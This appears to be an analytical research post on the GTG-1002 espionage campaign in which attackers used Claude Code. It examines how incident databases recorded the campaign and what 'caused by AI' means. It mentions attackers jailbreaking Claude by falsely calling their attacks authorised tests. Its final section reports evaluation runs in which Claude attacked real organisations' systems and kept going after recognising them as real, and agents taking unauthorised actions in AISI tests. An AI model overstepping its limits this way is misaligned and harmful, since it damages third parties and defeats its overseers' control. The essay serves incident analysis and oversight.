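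Anthropic's record is a better guide to whether its claims are reliable than its motives are, and that record is mixed. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then its chief information security officer, wrote that the company's Opus model could identify complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". According to The Stack, the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have made up both a flaw and its fix. But in the espionage case, Anthropic corrected the inflated request rate it had reported a day after publication, and it volunteered that Claude's results were unreliable.

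### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's later reporting addressed some of the criticism. Its September 2026 report names malware and gives indicators of compromise for several groups, including internet addresses that attackers used. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the report and that similar reporting from OpenAI lacks such indicators.

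The Russian case in that report is an example of outside confirmation, although only Anthropic could see what Claude did. Anthropic described the group tampering with hotel Wi-Fi to send malware to guests' devices. Microsoft had published findings from its own investigation of this method in July 2026, and linked the activity to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

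Martin's main reservation is that Anthropic didn't say how much misuse it detects overall. The company says it chose the cases because they were notable and novel, not because they were typical. Readers therefore can't tell from them how common such attacks are, or whether the number is rising because attackers are using Claude more or because Anthropic is getting better at catching them.

The report covers a period after the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic mentions the case briefly in its overview of cyber operations but offers no new evidence about it. It now calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", whereas in 2025 it left out "suspected". This may not mean that Anthropic has become less certain, since it uses the same word in the report for state-backed groups in general.

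Publishing more detail also gives critics more to use against a company. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, predicted that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it. He warned that if nobody encourages or requires companies to share such findings, "they'll stop". So far, Anthropic has published more after it was criticized in November 2025. But it can still choose which cases to disclose, and if it kept one quiet, even the victims might never learn that an AI was involved.

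## Should it count as an incident caused by AI?

Several organisations that track AI incidents or cyberattacks have recorded the campaign. They all drew mainly on Anthropic's account but describe the event differently, partly because they have different rules for including a case.

The AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* page lists the campaign as incident 1263. The database is a public archive of cases in which AI allegedly contributed to harm. Its editors wrote that a "purported" Chinese group "allegedly jailbroke" Claude Code, meaning the group bypassed its safeguards, and that the AI "reportedly" carried out the intrusions independently. They named Anthropic as the developer and the group as the deployer, the party that used the system.

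The cautious wording is the database's policy. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that the database records allegations without deciding whether they are true. An entry needs a specific event, some harm or near harm, and an AI system that helped bring it about. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI, but the AI "need not be the sole or dominant cause". Deliberate misuse also counts, so a campaign that people directed from start to finish with Claude's help could have received the same entry.

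The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an even less demanding definition. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain kinds of harm, including harm to property. Language models apply this definition to news stories, and the OECD does not verify the stories. The resulting entry, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, has the label "AI incident" and an AI-generated justification that the misuse of Claude "directly led to harm". One article mentioned sceptical experts, but the model gave it the same label because of the reported break-ins. That is a fair reading of the definition, which does not mention autonomy, so the label would probably be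 the same if Claude had done 20 percent of the work instead of 80.

MITRE lists the case as campaign C0062 in its ATT&CK catalogue, which defines a campaign as a set of intrusions with common targets and objectives, whether or not AI played a part. MITRE wrote that the agents worked with "minimal human involvement", but it also listed Claude Code, alongside open-source tools, among the capabilities the attackers had obtained. The catalogue helps defenders recognise methods, so MITRE didn't need to decide what caused the attacks.

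The House Committee on Homeland Security had no definition to apply. In the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), it called the campaign "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is probably the best short description of the four. But the text below refers to "an autonomous attack against the U.S. company", which drops "partially" and seems to make Anthropic the victim, when the group had used Anthropic's product to attack other organisations.

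### Many records, one source

The AI Incident Database has attached 34 reports to incident 1263, but a news story that repeats Anthropic's findings does not make them more likely to be true. The database treats the 34 reports as documents about one event, and under its guide, editors should consider whether each source is independent.

Repeated coverage can affect how the OECD's monitor labels an event. Its language models classify each article separately, and if the results differ, the event gets the most common classification. Thirty articles based on one company's report therefore count as thirty votes. The monitor also stops adding articles after four days and writes its summary when it first adds the event. Graham's testimony that most of the infiltration attempts had failed came a month later, too late to be included.

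The OECD's page contains at least one error. Anthropic wrote that the group had tried to get into roughly thirty targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The summary at the top of the page is consistent with this, describing attacks on around 30 organisations and data theft from "several". But further down, the AI-generated note on a National Review article describes a campaign that "successfully infiltrated about 30 entities". The error could have come from the article or from the model that summarised it.

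Other records could be misread in the same way. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, Claude reportedly performed tasks up to and including data extraction "across roughly 30 targets", and MITRE includes data theft among the operations "at approximately 30 entities". A hurried reader could easily conclude that every target lost data, though neither record states this. Another note on the OECD's page wrongly states that Claude's hallucinations helped to enable the attacks, whereas Anthropic had reported that they hindered the attackers.

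Academic papers have also presented the company's estimates as settled facts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) credits Anthropic's investigation but presents the 80 to 90 percent figure as a finding, without mentioning that it was an estimate or that anyone disputed it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) states that the campaign "marked a qualitative change" and cites Anthropic's report. Another footnote cites a law firm's memo to clients about Anthropic's disclosure, which looks like a second source but isn't independent.

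Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, makes the strongest claim, writing that GTG-1002 "settled a question" and that the language model is no longer the attacker's assistant but "is the attacker, supervised". Gorsky's two sources on the case are Anthropic's report and the House committee's letter asking Anthropic to testify. The committee wrote that letter because of Anthropic's disclosure and the press coverage that followed, so the letter can't corroborate the report. The word "supervised" also doesn't specify how much the supervisors did, which is the main dispute.

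### Four meanings of "caused by AI"

People who call this an AI-caused attack could mean at least four things: that AI was involved, that the attack would not have happened without it, that it let the attackers achieve much more than they would have without it (a large uplift), or that it made the important decisions. Password-cracking software gives a large uplift but makes no important decisions. A case can also fit a later meaning but not an earlier one. For example, an incompetent AI agent could make every decision in an attack and still achieve less than the attackers would have alone.

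The campaign passes the first test because Anthropic runs Claude and could see the hackers using it. Critics have mostly disputed how much Claude did, not whether the hackers used it.

The second test depends on what counts as the same attack. Without an AI model, a few operators would probably not have gone after 30 organisations at this pace, so the case meets the AI Incident Database's version of the test. It is much harder to know whether the same organisations would have been safe without AI. Chinese state hackers were breaking into companies long before AI agents existed, and this group relied on known methods. It might have assigned more people, switched to another model or dropped some targets, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

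Outsiders also cannot judge how much Claude added. Graham's ten-person estimate suggests a tenfold gain, but the fair comparison is with the same operator using ordinary hacking software, and nobody has published that comparison for this campaign. If, hypothetically, good scripts would have let one operator do the work of four people, Claude's contribution would be a gain of 2.5 times, or only 1.25 times if the scripts would have let the operator do the work of eight.

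The case fails the fourth test even on Anthropic's own account, because people chose the targets and authorised the break-ins. This arrangement fits well with the definition of intermediate autonomy used in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents that includes Claude Code. Under that definition, the AI does most tasks independently but relies on a person for "critical determinations".

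Ordinary people seem to draw a similar distinction. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read a fictional story in which an AI hacks bank accounts and rate each party's causal role from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, the user scored 82 on average and the AI 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI scored 80 and the user 51.

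GTG-1002's operators got the break-ins they wanted, so their case is closer to the first story, although they left many of the technical choices to Claude. Participants thought the theft in that story depended about equally on the AI and the user, but they still saw the user as the bigger cause, so they were treating the second and fourth tests as different questions. The experiments only measure intuitions about a made-up case, and those intuitions can't determine what a database should record.

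### How the wording changes a forecast

These distinctions matter in forecasting because someone has to decide whether an event fits a question's exact wording. Suppose forecasters had been asked three questions about 2025, and this campaign was the only relevant event.

1. Will attackers use AI in a breach of an organisation? This resolves yes. Claude's share of the work makes no difference.
2. Will a cyberattack take place with no human approval at any stage? This resolves no, because operators had to approve the main steps.
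3. Will AI do most of the work in a cyberattack, as confirmed by someone other than the AI's developer? This is undetermined. Anthropic's estimate would satisfy the first half, but no outsider has publicly confirmed it.

Many forecasting questions resolve to no if the required evidence hasn't appeared by the deadline. Under that rule the third question would also resolve to no, but because of the lack of confirmation, not because of what Claude did. The question should also specify what the outsider has to confirm, since a victim could confirm a break-in but not Claude's share of the work. Confirming that share would require seeing Anthropic's logs, and the question would have to define "most of the work", because the human share depends heavily on what is counted.

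Whether the incident counts can also depend on the date used. The AI Incident Database dates it to 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published its report, although the company had detected the activity in mid-September. A count of AI incidents before October could therefore include or exclude it. The database's current guide recommends using the date of the event itself, and the publication date only as a last resort.

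*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) asks how to count harm from one model when the harm is spread over many people or deployments. The AI Incident Database counts this campaign as one incident, which its rules allow for a coordinated operation. A forecaster counting breached organisations would get a handful, and one who relied on the National Review note would get 30.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

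In 2026 Claude broke into real organisations' systems without any malicious user. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this happened during exercises in which models had to find hidden information on a practice network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had got into real systems, across three organisations in all.

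In four of those runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude couldn't reach the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually identified the system as real, but it did not stop for that reason. In a separate incident, a newer research model did stop, but only after it had broken in.

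The four tests give quite different results for the two cases.

| Test | GTG-1002 campaign, 2025 | Evaluation incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI was involved | Met | Met |
| It would not have happened without AI | Probably met for an attack in this form; unknown for the break-ins themselves | Met, since no person was trying to attack these organisations |
| AI gave attackers a large uplift | Unknown | Does not apply, since there were no human attackers |
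| AI made the important decisions | Not met | Mostly met: people set the exercise, but Claude went after the real systems |

The evaluation incidents come closer to being "caused by AI" than the espionage campaign does, although the campaign was the more serious attack. People had told Claude to attack something in the evaluations, but nobody had approved an attack on a real organisation. If the second forecasting question covered 2026, these testing accidents could make it resolve yes, even if its writer was thinking of criminals and spies.

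A tracker that separates misuse from accidents would avoid this. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 AI incidents, has a workable rule. It classes a case as misuse if someone used the system contrary to its intended purpose, even if the system worked as designed. Harm caused by a system's errors or design during intended use goes in the other category. GTG-1002 is misuse under this rule, while the evaluation incidents arose from intended use. The OECD's justifications differ in a similar way. They describe Claude as "misused by hackers" in 2025, whereas the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) refers to a "malfunction" caused by misconfigured test environments.

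One reason to count misuse and accidents separately is that they need different remedies. Anthropic can respond to misuse by banning accounts and getting better at spotting false cover stories. To prevent accidents, it has to isolate its tests properly and train models to stop when they reach a real system. The totals also rise for different reasons. More misuse could mean that more criminals are using AI, while more accidents could mean that companies are running more tests or that their models have become less reliable. Someone who saw only the combined total couldn't tell which was happening.

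The categories still overlap, because a model can behave badly in either kind of case. GTG-1002 lied to Claude that its attacks were authorised tests, while Anthropic mistakenly told Claude that it was offline. In July, Anthropic considered the evaluation incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (the model itself behaving in ways its developer does not want). By September, it had identified two alignment problems in them. Claude showed "biased reasoning", tending to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

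In a related case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Misconfiguration can't explain this, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents built on that model and one of OpenAI's took 19 such actions in 10 of the institute's 122 runs. It recommends keeping evidence that an agent did something separate from evidence about why it did it. A tracker could do this by recording what the people involved intended in one field and how the model behaved in another. The GTG-1002 entry would then show hostile users and a model that accepted their cover story.

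Anthropic has also allowed more outside scrutiny of the evaluation incidents than of the espionage campaign. It arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents, and said in July that METR would have access to all the transcripts. A reviewer with the same access to the GTG-1002 logs could check Claude's share of the work without publishing the prompts or naming the victims.
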